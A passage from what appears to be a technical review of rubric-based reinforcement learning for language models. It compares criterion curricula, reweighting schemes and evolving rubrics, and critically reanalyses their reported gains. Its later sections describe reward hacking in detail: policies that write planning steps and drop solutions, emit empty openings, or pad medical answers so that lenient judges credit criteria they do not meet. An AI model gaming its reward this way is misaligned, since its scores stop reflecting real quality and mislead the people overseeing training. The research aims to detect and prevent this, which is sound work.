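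The untrained model averaged about 94% on the four easy criteria, already above the 0.9 threshold. If training used the same judge, λ could have started to rise right after the first 20 steps. Chen and colleagues report that easy scores climbed early in training before settling above 0.9, so the judge used in training may have been stricter than the one used to sort the criteria. Either way, the first stage began with skills the model largely had.

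One of their observations does fit the idea of a hierarchy. Scores on the easy criteria stayed high while the weight moved to the hard ones. Training on coherent, well-grounded reasoning may have been enough to maintain the simpler skills it depends on, although the reward for correct answers could have done the same. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) keeps half of the total weight on earlier criteria whenever it adds a new one, so it doesn't rely on the harder criteria to maintain earlier skills.

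A low pass rate also doesn't show that the policy lacks a prerequisite. *RuACT* took 100 criteria that Qwen3-4B had failed in all eight of its attempts at a medical question. In fresh attempts, the model met them 1.13% of the time, compared with 91.25% when the prompt stated the criterion. The model had the necessary skills but rarely used them without being told to, so it didn't need practice on easier criteria. However, medical criteria often require a particular piece of content, while a long chain of visual reasoning may depend more on skills learned earlier.

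The pass rate thus combines the effects of a missing prerequisite, a habit the policy hasn't formed, and a strict judge, which all call for different treatment. The item response model of Yazdani and colleagues also represents difficulty as a property of the criterion and doesn't identify its source.

### Where the gain comes from

The headline result of RuCL is a gain of 7.83 points over the untrained model, averaged over seven benchmarks of visual mathematics and general visual reasoning. Chen and colleagues also trained simpler versions on the same data, which makes it possible to divide up the gain:

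| Training | Average of seven benchmarks | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.23% | |
| Correct answers only | 57.13% | 4.90 |
| Answers and six criteria with equal weights | 57.56% | 0.43 |
| Easy criteria first, linear ramp | 58.41% | 0.85 |
| Easy criteria first, S-shaped ramp (RuCL) | 60.06% | 1.65 |

Ordinary training on correct answers accounts for 63% of the improvement. The full curriculum scores 2.50 points higher than equal weighting, and about two thirds of that gain depends on the shape of the ramp.

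Even the smaller steps are uncertain, because the published figures are inconsistent. On the three general benchmarks, equal weights scored 55.44, 50.11 and 77.00, which average 60.85, but the table gives 59.29. If the individual scores are right, the linear ramp did no better than equal weights on these benchmarks, since it averaged 60.79. If the wrong average was also used in the overall result, equal weights would have scored about 58.2 overall instead of 57.56, and the linear ramp's lead would shrink from 0.85 points to about 0.2. Alternatively, the average may be right and one of the scores a misprint.

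The S-shaped ramp has a clearer lead, but more than half of its advantage over the linear ramp comes from one benchmark, which tests counting objects in images. The S-shaped ramp scored 85.50% there, compared with 79.50% for the linear ramp. On the four mathematics benchmarks, it led by only about half a point on average.

The settings seem to matter more than the theory suggests. When Chen and colleagues required only 10 steps above the threshold instead of 20, the average fell to 57.81%, almost the same as with equal weights. With 30 steps it was 59.67%. They attribute the drop at 10 steps to changing criteria too early, which is possible if the easy scores fluctuated around 0.9. But another result suggests that separate training runs differ a lot. Raising the weight on the answer from 0.7 to 0.9 gave an accuracy of 53.78% on WeMath, one of the mathematics benchmarks, below the untrained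 model's 58.52%. Training on the answer alone had raised the mathematics benchmarks by about 5 points on average, so it is odd that such a similar reward would lower accuracy. The tables give one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs.

The comparison with equal weights also changes more than the order of the criteria. With equal weights, each hard criterion contributes 0.05 to the reward throughout training. In RuCL it contributes nothing at first and 0.15 at the end, while the easy criteria drop out. The gain could therefore come from concentrating the weight on the two criteria that best separate the attempts, in which case the easy stage would only delay training on them. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' explanation that the S-shaped ramp helps because it reaches the full hard weight sooner and leaves more time to train at that weight. Starting with the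 hard criteria would leave even more time. Training on only the hard criteria from the first step would show whether the easy stage contributes anything, and reversing the order would be a further test.

### Following progress instead of difficulty

In *SPARD*, Zhi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) increase the weight of whichever criteria are improving, so they don't have to decide in advance which ones are easy. They train models on about 5,400 requests from real chatbot conversations. A judge, DeepSeek-R1, grades each response from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, including correctness, fluency, level of detail and tone.

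For each criterion *i*, the program keeps a running mean μ of the scores and a running standard deviation σ. It combines them into a cautious score, *L* = μ − 0.1σ, so that an improvement counts for less if the scores have also become more erratic. The change in this score, *Q*, then sets the new weight:

$$w_{t+1}^i=\frac{w_t^i\,e^{\eta Q_t^i}}{\sum_j w_t^j\,e^{\eta Q_t^j}},\qquad Q_t^i=L_t^i-L_{t-1}^i$$

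Zhi and colleagues set η to 3. If two criteria start with equal weight and only one improves, by 0.1, that criterion's share of the weight rises from 50% to 57%. A criterion that has stopped improving loses weight whether the policy has mastered it or cannot meet it at all. This weighting fits the calculation of mixed groups better than a rule that starts with the highest pass rates does.

The formula does not quite do what Zhi and colleagues intend, however, which is to tell criteria that have reached a plateau from those still improving. Each *Q* is a difference, and successive updates multiply, so the differences add up as they do in potential-based shaping:

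$$w_T^i\;\propto\;w_0^i\,e^{\eta\,(L_T^i-L_0^i)}$$

The weight depends on how much a criterion has improved since training began. One that rose by 0.3 early on and then stalled has the same weight as one that has just reached the same gain and is still rising. Both have about 2.5 times the weight of a criterion that has not moved. Hard criteria that take a long time to respond could therefore receive less and less attention. (SPARD updates the weights only at intervals, so the result is exact only if it measures each gain from the previous update.)

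SPARD also reweights the training data, which it sorts into coding, knowledge questions, rewriting and creative writing. For each category, it measures how much the scores on each criterion vary within a group of responses. Categories with wide variation on the currently favored criteria count for more in the update. This weighting directly favors data with the within-group differences that GRPO needs.

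Together, the two parts raised the average over seven benchmarks from 48.46 with equal weights to 50.03 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 62.17 to 63.69 for Qwen3-8B. Zhi and colleagues also tested each part alone on five of the benchmarks. Averaging their scores gives the following:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 55.9 | 67.0 |
| Changing weights of criteria | 56.5 | 67.4 |
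| Changing weights of data | 57.2 | 68.6 |
| Both | 58.0 | 68.9 |

Most of SPARD's benefit comes from its changing data weights, which favor requests on which the responses differ. By themselves, these weights gained 1.3 and 1.6 points, while the changing criterion weights gained 0.6 and 0.4. The criterion weights helped most with creative writing and multi-turn conversation. But Qwen3-8B scored 1.5 points higher on GPQA-Diamond without them, a difference of only about three questions. On the same five benchmarks, the full method beat equal weights by 1.2 points with a larger model of 14 billion parameters and by 0.2 with one of 32 billion.

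### Separating tasks that conflict

Another reason to train in stages is that some goals interfere with one another. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on strict instruction-following and open-ended creative tasks together. Mixing the two often lowered overall performance, probably because the objectives conflicted. They call this a "seesaw effect".

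Huang and colleagues' solution was to train in two stages. The first stage covers instructions whose requirements a program can often check, such as a word limit, and uses fixed rubrics for requirements it can't check. The second covers creative and social tasks, with reference answers and criteria written for each request. They present this as a pragmatic measure and do not claim it is definitive.

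Like RuCL's schedule, this one moves from basic requirements to subtler ones, but it changes the tasks as well as the criteria. The second stage also adds a rubric that penalizes forms of reward hacking found in the early runs. Any of these changes could explain an improvement, so an improvement is not evidence that easy criteria should come before hard ones on the same task.

Huang and colleagues filter the training examples before and between stages, using the scores of the model's responses. They discard the highest-scoring examples because these offer little to learn from, and the lowest-scoring ones because they may be noisy or poorly made. Each stage therefore leaves out both extremes of difficulty, although the stages progress from basic to advanced.

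The trained model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 65.29 to 70.50, with large gains in writing and emotional intelligence. Instruction-following results, the main focus of the first stage, were mixed. Scores rose by 4.50 points on Collie and 6.11 on IFScale but fell by 1.85 on IFEval, which uses a program to check explicit constraints. The decline may mean that the second stage eroded part of what the first had taught, a risk for any curriculum that stops rewarding its early criteria. Scores from the end of the first stage would show whether IFEval fell only after the creative training began.

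## What does a changing set of criteria do that a fixed one does not?

Changing the criteria during training might help even if it matters little which ones come first. A fixed rubric stops distinguishing between answers once the policy meets nearly all its criteria, as happened with DRACO's fixed rubric within about 25 training steps. A policy that trains on the same criteria for a long time may also learn to satisfy them in ways that make its work worse. New criteria could relieve both problems, but they make it harder to tell from the training scores whether the policy is improving.

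### A new criterion every 100 steps

*Rubric Curriculum RL*, which Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, trains Qwen3-4B to write short stories without human feedback or a stronger model. The judge is a frozen copy of the untrained policy. For each writing prompt the policy produces eight stories, and the judge compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. On criterion *m*, the reward of story *i* is the share of the other stories that it beats:

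$$R_i^{(m)}=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}y_{i\succ j}^{(m)}$$

Here *G* is the number of stories, and *y* is 1 if the judge prefers story *i* to story *j* on that criterion and 0 otherwise. A story that beats five of the other seven scores 0.71.

Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. Every 100 steps the program adds another, such as plot coherence, character depth or natural dialogue, until there are 13. The newest criterion has half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. At step 450, for example, the fifth criterion ("show, don't tell") has a weight of 0.5 and the first four have 0.125 each. RuCL drops its easy criteria by the end, whereas this schedule keeps every criterion. Early criteria still get far more weight over the full 1,300 steps. Following the prompt gets about 20% of the total, and originality, which is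 added last, gets about 4%.

The method relies on the judge being better at recognising a good story than the policy is at writing one. Motwani and colleagues make this precise by letting the judge choose between two answers to the same prompt. The expected gain in true quality over taking one answer at random is

$$\mathrm{Gap}=\mu\,\nu$$

where μ is the average difference in quality between the two answers, and ν is how far the judge's chance of picking the better one exceeds one half, with large differences counting for more. If two stories differ by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 75% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. For a small, idealised update with this kind of reward, they prove that the policy's quality rises in proportion to the gap. Learning therefore stalls if the answers become equally good or if the judge can no longer tell which is better. It goes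 backwards if the judge starts to prefer the worse ones.

### Too long on one criterion

The pace of 100 steps comes from a separate experiment. Motwani and colleagues trained several models for 200 steps, each on a single criterion, and regularly compared their stories with the untrained model's. The average win rate kept rising on the criterion used in training, but on overall quality it rose only until about step 100 and then fell.

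A story can nearly always contain more sensory detail, for instance, but the detail eventually starts to crowd out the plot. In the formula, ν would have turned negative, because the judge's verdicts on one criterion at first favored stories that were better overall and later favored worse ones.

This result also casts doubt on RuCL's approach of waiting for mastery before changing the criteria. Overall quality began to decline while the score on the trained criterion was still improving, so a rule based only on that score could have changed the criteria too late.

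The experiment is only a rough guide to the right pace. It averages over a few criteria, which may have peaked at different times, and it gives the single criterion all the weight. In the curriculum, every criterion after the first has at most half the weight, so it might take longer to do harm. For medical questions, Motwani and colleagues chose 50 steps per criterion. They leave detecting each criterion's turning point automatically to future work.

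### Comparison or change?

The method differs from an ordinary rubric reward by comparing answers in pairs and introducing the criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues tested these two changes separately. FictionBench measures how often GPT-5.2 prefers the trained model's story to the untrained model's. The HealthBench columns give the improvement over the untrained model, first on the full benchmark and then on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals validated.

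| Training | FictionBench win rate | HealthBench, full | HealthBench, validated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, graded | 57.5% | +8.26% | +7.53% |
| Curriculum, graded | 55.7% | +13.40% | +23.87% |
| Fixed rubric, compared in pairs | 69.6% | – | – |
| Curriculum, compared in pairs | 73.9% | +14.60% | +25.38% |

In fiction, most of the benefit comes from having the judge compare stories instead of grading them. With a fixed rubric, comparison adds 12.1 points. The curriculum adds another 4.3 points when the judge compares stories, but lowers the score by 1.8 points when it grades them. Both effects of the curriculum could be noise, because one FictionBench evaluation covers only 40 pairs of stories and its sampling error can be as large as seven points. GPT-5.2 judges each pair seven times, which reduces the noise in its verdicts but not the error from using so few stories.

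On HealthBench, the curriculum accounts for most of the gain, and comparison adds little. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to grade on an absolute scale. A grader can judge more definitely whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects than whether a story has a clear plot, so comparison has less to add. However, the table has no HealthBench result for comparison without the curriculum, so it doesn't show how much comparison could have achieved by itself.

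The HealthBench gain may also come partly from judging the criteria separately. In the fixed-rubric baseline, the judge reads the whole list and returns one grade, while the curriculum's judge considers one criterion at a time. Under Motwani and colleagues' analysis, a single comparison of closely matched answers on 13 equally weighted criteria carries about 1/13², or 0.6%, as much information about any one criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone. A version that used all 13 criteria from the start, judging each separately, would show what introducing them gradually adds.

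However, comparing every pair of answers separately on each criterion requires many verdicts. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so with 13 criteria the judge gives 364 verdicts per prompt, compared with eight if it grades each answer once. For larger groups, Motwani and colleagues propose a tournament, which would need far fewer comparisons.

Three human annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the fully trained model's to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time, with no significant preference for longer stories. They did not compare the method with a fixed rubric, so this result reflects the whole method rather than the curriculum alone. On FictionBench, GPT-5.2 preferred the full method to the graded fixed rubric in 71.4% of cases, but that comparison still combines both ingredients.

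The curriculum's own effect is easier to see in the variety of the writing. A policy's entropy measures how widely it spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The full method kept 93% of the initial entropy, compared with 73% for the graded fixed rubric. With comparison but no curriculum, entropy had already dropped to 83% of its initial value within 300 steps. Stories also repeated more phrases than the untrained model's after training with the fixed rubric, and fewer after training with the full method.

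Variety matters for learning as well as for readers. If all eight stories are nearly the same, μ is close to zero and the judge has nothing useful to compare. This may be why the full method kept improving to about 75% on FictionBench by step 1,300, while the fixed rubric levelled off between 55% and 65% (averages over five runs).

### Does the order matter?

Motwani and colleagues ordered their criteria from basic storytelling to style and originality, so that training would not increase novelty at the expense of coherence. Three random orders gave FictionBench win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, compared with 73.9% for the planned order. Their HealthBench criteria had no planned order. If the policy had to learn easy criteria before hard ones, at least some of the random orders should have done worse. Motwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from concentrating on one criterion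 at a time and then changing it.

On the other writing benchmark, Creative Writing v3, win rates and Elo ratings rank the three random orders in opposite ways. Their win rates were 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%, compared with 69.3% for the planned order. Their Elo ratings, which rank models by the outcomes of many comparisons, were 1638, 1548 and 1421 respectively. These measures are too inconsistent to show which order is best or to prove that order is irrelevant.

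A model that could barely write would also be a better test of whether a model must learn the basics first. Qwen3-4B could already follow instructions and write coherent text, so, like RuCL's policy, it may have had few basics left to learn.

Without the extra weight on the newest criterion, the FictionBench win rate was 72.1%, so the weighting contributed little. Another variant randomly dropped criteria from the rubric, so the reward kept changing but in no set order. This raised the FictionBench win rate from 57.5% with the full fixed rubric to 65.7%, but it lowered the Creative Writing v3 win rate from 61.1% to 55.4%, so random change can help, but not reliably.

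### Taking turns between groups of criteria

A schedule can also rotate through the criteria instead of accumulating them. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sort HealthBench's criteria into five groups: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness, and communication quality. Each epoch uses only one group, and the reward is the weighted share of that group's criteria that the answer meets.

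They compared this method, ARL-RR, with the usual weighted total on 1,000 questions kept out of training, and averaged the results over five runs. The score rose from 0.556 to 0.576 for a model of 1.7 billion parameters, and from 0.762 to 0.788 for one of 14 billion. For the 4-billion-parameter model they also varied the order of the groups:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
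| Weighted total | 0.690 |
| Alternation in a fixed order | 0.716 |
| Alternation, average of five random orders | 0.712 |
| Order found by search, using 10% of the data | 0.718 |
| Order found by search, using 20% of the data | 0.738 |
| Order found by search, using 30% of the data | 0.746 |

Random orders did almost as well as the fixed one, which agrees with the FictionBench result. The search did better than both. Before each epoch, it trains a copy of the policy on each group with a small part of the data and selects the group whose copy scores best. The search could have selected the same group repeatedly, but over 15 epochs it selected each group exactly three times, so only the order differed.

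A good order may therefore exist even if a developer cannot guess it from how difficult the criteria seem. Searching for it with 20% of the data doubles the total computing time. The search also selects the best of five copies 15 times. If it compared the copies on the same 1,000 questions used for the final scores, some of its advantage would come from fitting those questions.

Lan and colleagues argue that alternation helps because the separate rewards vary more than their weighted total, which gives the policy a stronger signal. An average of several imperfectly correlated scores varies less than the scores themselves. In their measurements, the variance within a group of 16 answers was 0.10 for the weighted total and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the five separate rewards.

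But the paper's version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes any difference in scale. Alternation does change which answers score higher, since an accurate but incomplete answer wins in the accuracy epoch and loses in the completeness epoch. It also gives each group of criteria the same amount of training, while in the weighted total a group with many heavily weighted criteria can dominate. Training on a fixed total that weights each group equally would show whether this rebalancing explains the gain.

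### Rewriting the criteria as the policy improves

All these schedules draw on a list of criteria that exists before training. Other methods write new criteria in response to what the policy currently does. One is DR Tulu, the research agent compared with RubricEM. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outside model maintains DR Tulu's pool of criteria and updates it using the policy's latest responses. Online Rubrics Elicitation derives new criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses, which Lan and colleagues describe as a defence against reward hacking.

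Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics* (a different work from *EvoRubric*), object that methods of this kind usually need a powerful external model, and that many update the criteria only once per epoch. In their method, the policy and the rubric writer share one base model and train at every step. They reward the writer partly for the standard deviation of the scores its rubric gives the current answers. For a single yes-or-no criterion, this is zero when every answer gets the same verdict and highest, at 0.5, when half of the answers pass. This reward encourages the writer to replace a criterion as soon as the policy has mastered it.

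However, a criterion can separate answers without measuring anything worthwhile. For example, a group of answers might split perfectly by whether they open with a heading. Ding and colleagues therefore also reward the rubric writer for staying close to an existing rubric and for writing criteria that help the policy revise its answers.

*EvoRubric* deals with the same danger without a reference rubric. One model writes eight responses to a question, then reads them and writes four sets of new criteria. A frozen copy of the starting model rejects criteria that are wrong, redundant or unsupported by the question, and a separate, fixed judge applies the rest. The model that writes the criteria gets a higher reward for a set if its criteria pass this check, if they distinguish the responses, and if the resulting scores correlate with those from the other three sets. The program keeps up to ten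 new criteria for each question and drops any that every response satisfies. A fixed base rubric remains part of the reward throughout.

Guan and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods, averaging three training runs over five benchmarks of medicine, writing and science:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.30 | 54.53 |
| Fixed rubric | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Rubric rewritten by a separate, untrained model | 53.19 | 59.07 |
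| *EvoRubric* | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Changing the criteria brought almost no benefit by itself. In the third row, where a model of the same size rewrote the criteria without having learned to do so, the smaller policy gained 0.29 points and the larger one 0.02. The benefit appeared only when the rubric writer was also learning and its criteria had to pass the checks. When Guan and colleagues stopped training the writer directly but kept the rest of the system, scores on two medical benchmarks fell by 3.55 and 3.82 points.

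This is consistent with the results from random orders. Motwani and colleagues wrote all 13 criteria beforehand, so every change introduced something they wanted the policy to learn. An untrained rubric writer may produce criteria that are vague or repeat what the rubric already covers.

*EvoLM* (2026) also trains a rubric writer together with the policy, and the writer learns to produce more criteria that check an explicit requirement, such as a keyword to include or avoid. These made up 7.7% of the criteria that Qwen3-8B wrote when simply prompted, and between 17.2% and 20.3% after joint training. Such criteria are more definite, so a judge should find them easier to apply consistently. In *RLAC*, Wu et al. (2026) report that a critic trained alongside the policy works better than a fixed one in both factual writing and programming.

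Shan and Shao warn that joint training risks feedback loops, criteria that drift from their purpose, and dependence on the evaluator. Agreement between several rubric sets is only a partial safeguard. In *EvoRubric*, the same model writes all four sets, so they can all miss the same flaw, and the frozen copy that checks them may miss it too. The fixed base rubric limits how far the reward can drift.

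### Criteria as temporary hints

A developer can also leave the reward alone and change the policy's prompt, which can help when no answer in a group meets a criterion. In *RuACT*'s test, a reminder in the prompt was usually enough. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) introduced RuscaRL, which puts rubric criteria into the prompt as hints and gradually withdraws them so that the policy learns to meet the criteria without them.

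RuscaRL's paper reports gains on a range of benchmarks, but the method averaged 56.9% on the seven medical and science benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues later used to test CoCA, compared with 60.3% for the plain rubric total. This may be because hints change which answers the policy learns from. An answer that is natural with a hint may be very unlikely without it, and users will not supply the hint.

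In *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this with a method called RSRL. Before training, a language model groups the criteria of many questions into shared capabilities, such as using evidence. Before each update, the policy answers without help, and the program finds the capability that falls furthest below a set threshold. It offers guidance only if the shortfall is large and few or none of the answers show the capability. The guidance stops once these conditions no longer hold, so its end depends on the policy's progress rather than a timetable.

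While guidance is active, the policy writes half of the answers with it and half without. The program then weights each answer *y* by

$$\omega(y)=\frac{P_0(y)}{\tfrac12P_0(y)+\tfrac12Q(y)}$$

where *P*₀ is the probability of the answer without guidance and *Q* its probability with guidance. An answer that guidance makes nine times as likely gets a weight of 0.2, and no answer can get more than 2. The update therefore represents what the policy would learn from its unguided answers.

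The correction can also cancel much of the benefit of the hints. If guidance makes each token of a 500-token answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times as likely, and its weight falls to 0.014. The answers that most needed the hint would then contribute least to the update. RSRL limits this problem by capping the strength of the guidance and checking that writing with and without hints overlaps, but this also restricts how much new behavior the hints can introduce.

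Huang and colleagues report a gain on scientific questions of up to 7.43 points over the starting model, and up to 7.60 over reinforcement learning that does not use the rubric's structure. The relative gains, 11.52% and 11.81%, imply that the reinforcement learning baseline scored slightly below the starting model. The largest reported advantage is therefore over a baseline that training had not improved on that test. It also combines the effect of the hints with that of a separate rule that gives extra credit for the weak capability.

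### Scores that no longer line up

Hints leave the scoring rule intact, but every change to the criteria changes what a score means. An answer that meets three of four equally weighted criteria scores 0.75. If the program adds two more criteria with the same weight and the answer misses both, its score drops to 0.50. A policy can therefore improve while its average reward falls. For example, DRACO's agent failed far more of its criteria than the agent with the fixed rubric, yet it completed more of the normal tasks.

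With pairwise comparison, the mean reward of a group is always one half, however good the policy is, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The developer therefore cannot use the mean to see whether training is working. Motwani and colleagues count the constant mean as an advantage, because the policy cannot raise it by exploiting the judge.

Changing the criteria does not interfere with GRPO's update as long as the judge applies the same criteria to every answer in a group. But scores from different stages are not comparable. If the training program keeps the checkpoint with the highest reward, it might choose one from a period with easy criteria. If it reuses old answers with their old scores, it mixes two standards. PPO's value network has to relearn its predictions after each change. SPARD gives more weight to criteria whose scores are rising, so it would treat a score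 change caused by rewording a criterion as progress or decline.

To follow progress, a developer needs a measure that stays the same throughout training. Gandhi and colleagues had two such measures for DRACO, since they could score its attempts against the old fixed rubric and also run the unit tests. A fixed rubric can still measure progress after it has become useless as a reward, as long as the policy does not train on it. If it remains in the reward, as *EvoRubric*'s base rubric does, its scores can keep rising while the answers get worse, which happened in the single-criterion experiment.

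## When does shaping make learning worse?

Extra rewards make learning worse when the policy finds an easier way to earn them than doing the task. This is easiest to measure in small game-like environments, where a program can check whether the agent succeeded. In Wang and colleagues' key-and-door task, one of the shaping rewards that the language model wrote gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, as the simulated cyclist did, and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

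More sensible bonuses can also make learning worse. In FourRooms, a navigation task with a single subgoal, agents succeeded 27.2% of the time without shaping, 23.3% with the language model's revised rewards, and 17.7% with rewards designed and tuned by people. These are averages over ten training runs.

Wang and colleagues' program raises an alarm when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. This catches the agent that walks in circles. But the alarm also seems to interrupt rewards that are working. On another task, success across three training runs rose from 71% to 100% when they switched the alarm off.

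This kind of alarm needs a measure of success, but developers mostly use rubrics when they don't have one. Researchers then have to compare the training judge's scores with a better judge's scores, or with scores on criteria that weren't used to train the policy.

### Step scores that add up

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a process reward model. With the usual return, which adds up the scores for each solution step, performance collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the average over five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The policy had learned to write planning steps, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where it could make mistakes.

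Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. Some invented scores show the difference:

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and solves correctly | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Plans and makes a mistake | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Plans at greater length and makes the same mistake | 0.9 five times, 0.2, −0.5 | 4.2 | −0.5 |
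| Plans and stops | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Under the sum, three extra planning steps lift the wrong answer above the correct one. Under the minimum they earn nothing. In practice, the program leaves the return alone and rescales each step's score *r*ᵢ:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

With *T* at 0.1, the setting in the experiments, 99.9% of the weight in the second row falls on the mistake.

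With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and needed only about 30% as many steps as training on final answers to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. Final accuracy was about the same. Cheng and colleagues report averages of 49.3% with step scores and 48.3% with final answers, but their five individual results for step scores also average 48.3%.

Using the minimum step score does not prevent the failure in the last row of the table, because an answer that attempts nothing contains no bad step. At about training step 270, the policy began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so it gave these harmless openings high scores with no information about whether a solution would follow. This happened in every run that relied on step scores alone.

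Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse. The same checks had not prevented it with the sum, so the training needed both changes. The combination also raised the average to 53.3%, but nearly all the gain came from one competition test, AMC23. The gain on the other four benchmarks was 0.6 points. With two other models, the combination beat the better single reward by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

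How the program subtracts the group's average also matters. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average once per step, answers with more steps lost more reward, and the policy learned to put the whole answer into one very long step. A developer who rewards steps should therefore plot the reward against the number of steps as well as against accuracy.

### Criteria met on the surface

A rubric score can rise without any improvement in the answer when the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. It can also rise when the answer meets more criteria but gets worse in ways the rubric omits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed their Scale AI study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, to separate these causes.

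Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini (also the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*), or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same criteria. The researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

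| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Testing the judge before training would have understated the problem. On the untrained model's medical answers, 10.3% of all GPT-4o-mini verdicts were false passes. The two percentages have different denominators, but the rise during training shows that the policy increasingly produced answers that the judge graded wrongly. On HealthBench, the policy with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy with the strong judge improved until the end of training. Each setting had one training run, but two larger policies showed the same pattern with the weak judge.

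Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mere mention of the topic. On the bicarbonate question, for instance, the criterion requires recommending 150 mEq as a cautious partial correction, but a judge might pass an answer that recommends some partial correction. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions, so splitting compound criteria into single requirements should help with any judge.

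The other problem persisted with a stronger judge. When the three frontier judges compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues point to the rubrics' weighting, with 90.2% on criteria that reward including something and 8.6% on criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content.

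*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains the same reversal differently, attributing it mainly to adding the verdicts. In its experiments, a language model scores medical answers both on HealthBench's criteria for each question (called coverage) and on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used. One trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

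| Training of Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Physician criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, each group must hold as a whole | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

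The second, fifth and sixth rows use identical criteria, so combining them differently recovered part of the loss. Length and weights made little difference. But even the best version in the table recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, so aggregation explains less than half of the decline. The rest is compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' account, because no grouping can penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. Failure clauses are meant to fill such gaps by voiding a group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

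Requiring all the yes-or-no criteria in a group to hold is the same as taking their minimum. When the experiment merged all the criteria into one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers, so those sets gave the policy no learning signal. A single overall grade avoids this problem and needs no grouping, and in medicine it did as well as the rewritten groups. In science, however, the rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points, compared with at most 3.2 for the simpler alternatives.

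Rubric training does not always end this way. With the ordinary weighted sum, held-out scores for writing rose by 16.0 points, and judges who saw no rubric nearly always preferred the trained model's texts. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges from different model families regraded the answers without the rubric, and the improvement remained. Those judges had a correct answer for reference, so an answer that only looked thorough was less likely to get a high grade.

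A developer can look for the medical problem before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edits the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measures the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about the same size of change as a harmless paraphrase produced. The test needs only judge calls, and it is worth running before training because the damage can come early. In a retrained version, the score on the physician criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

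### Judges that repeat their mistakes

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score *J* as a sum:

$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon$$

Here *r* is the true quality, *B* is the judge's bias, and ε is random noise. Reward hacking is training that raises the average *B*. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels a bias that adds the same amount to every answer. The harmful biases are those the policy can trigger, for example by writing longer answers or praising its own answer.

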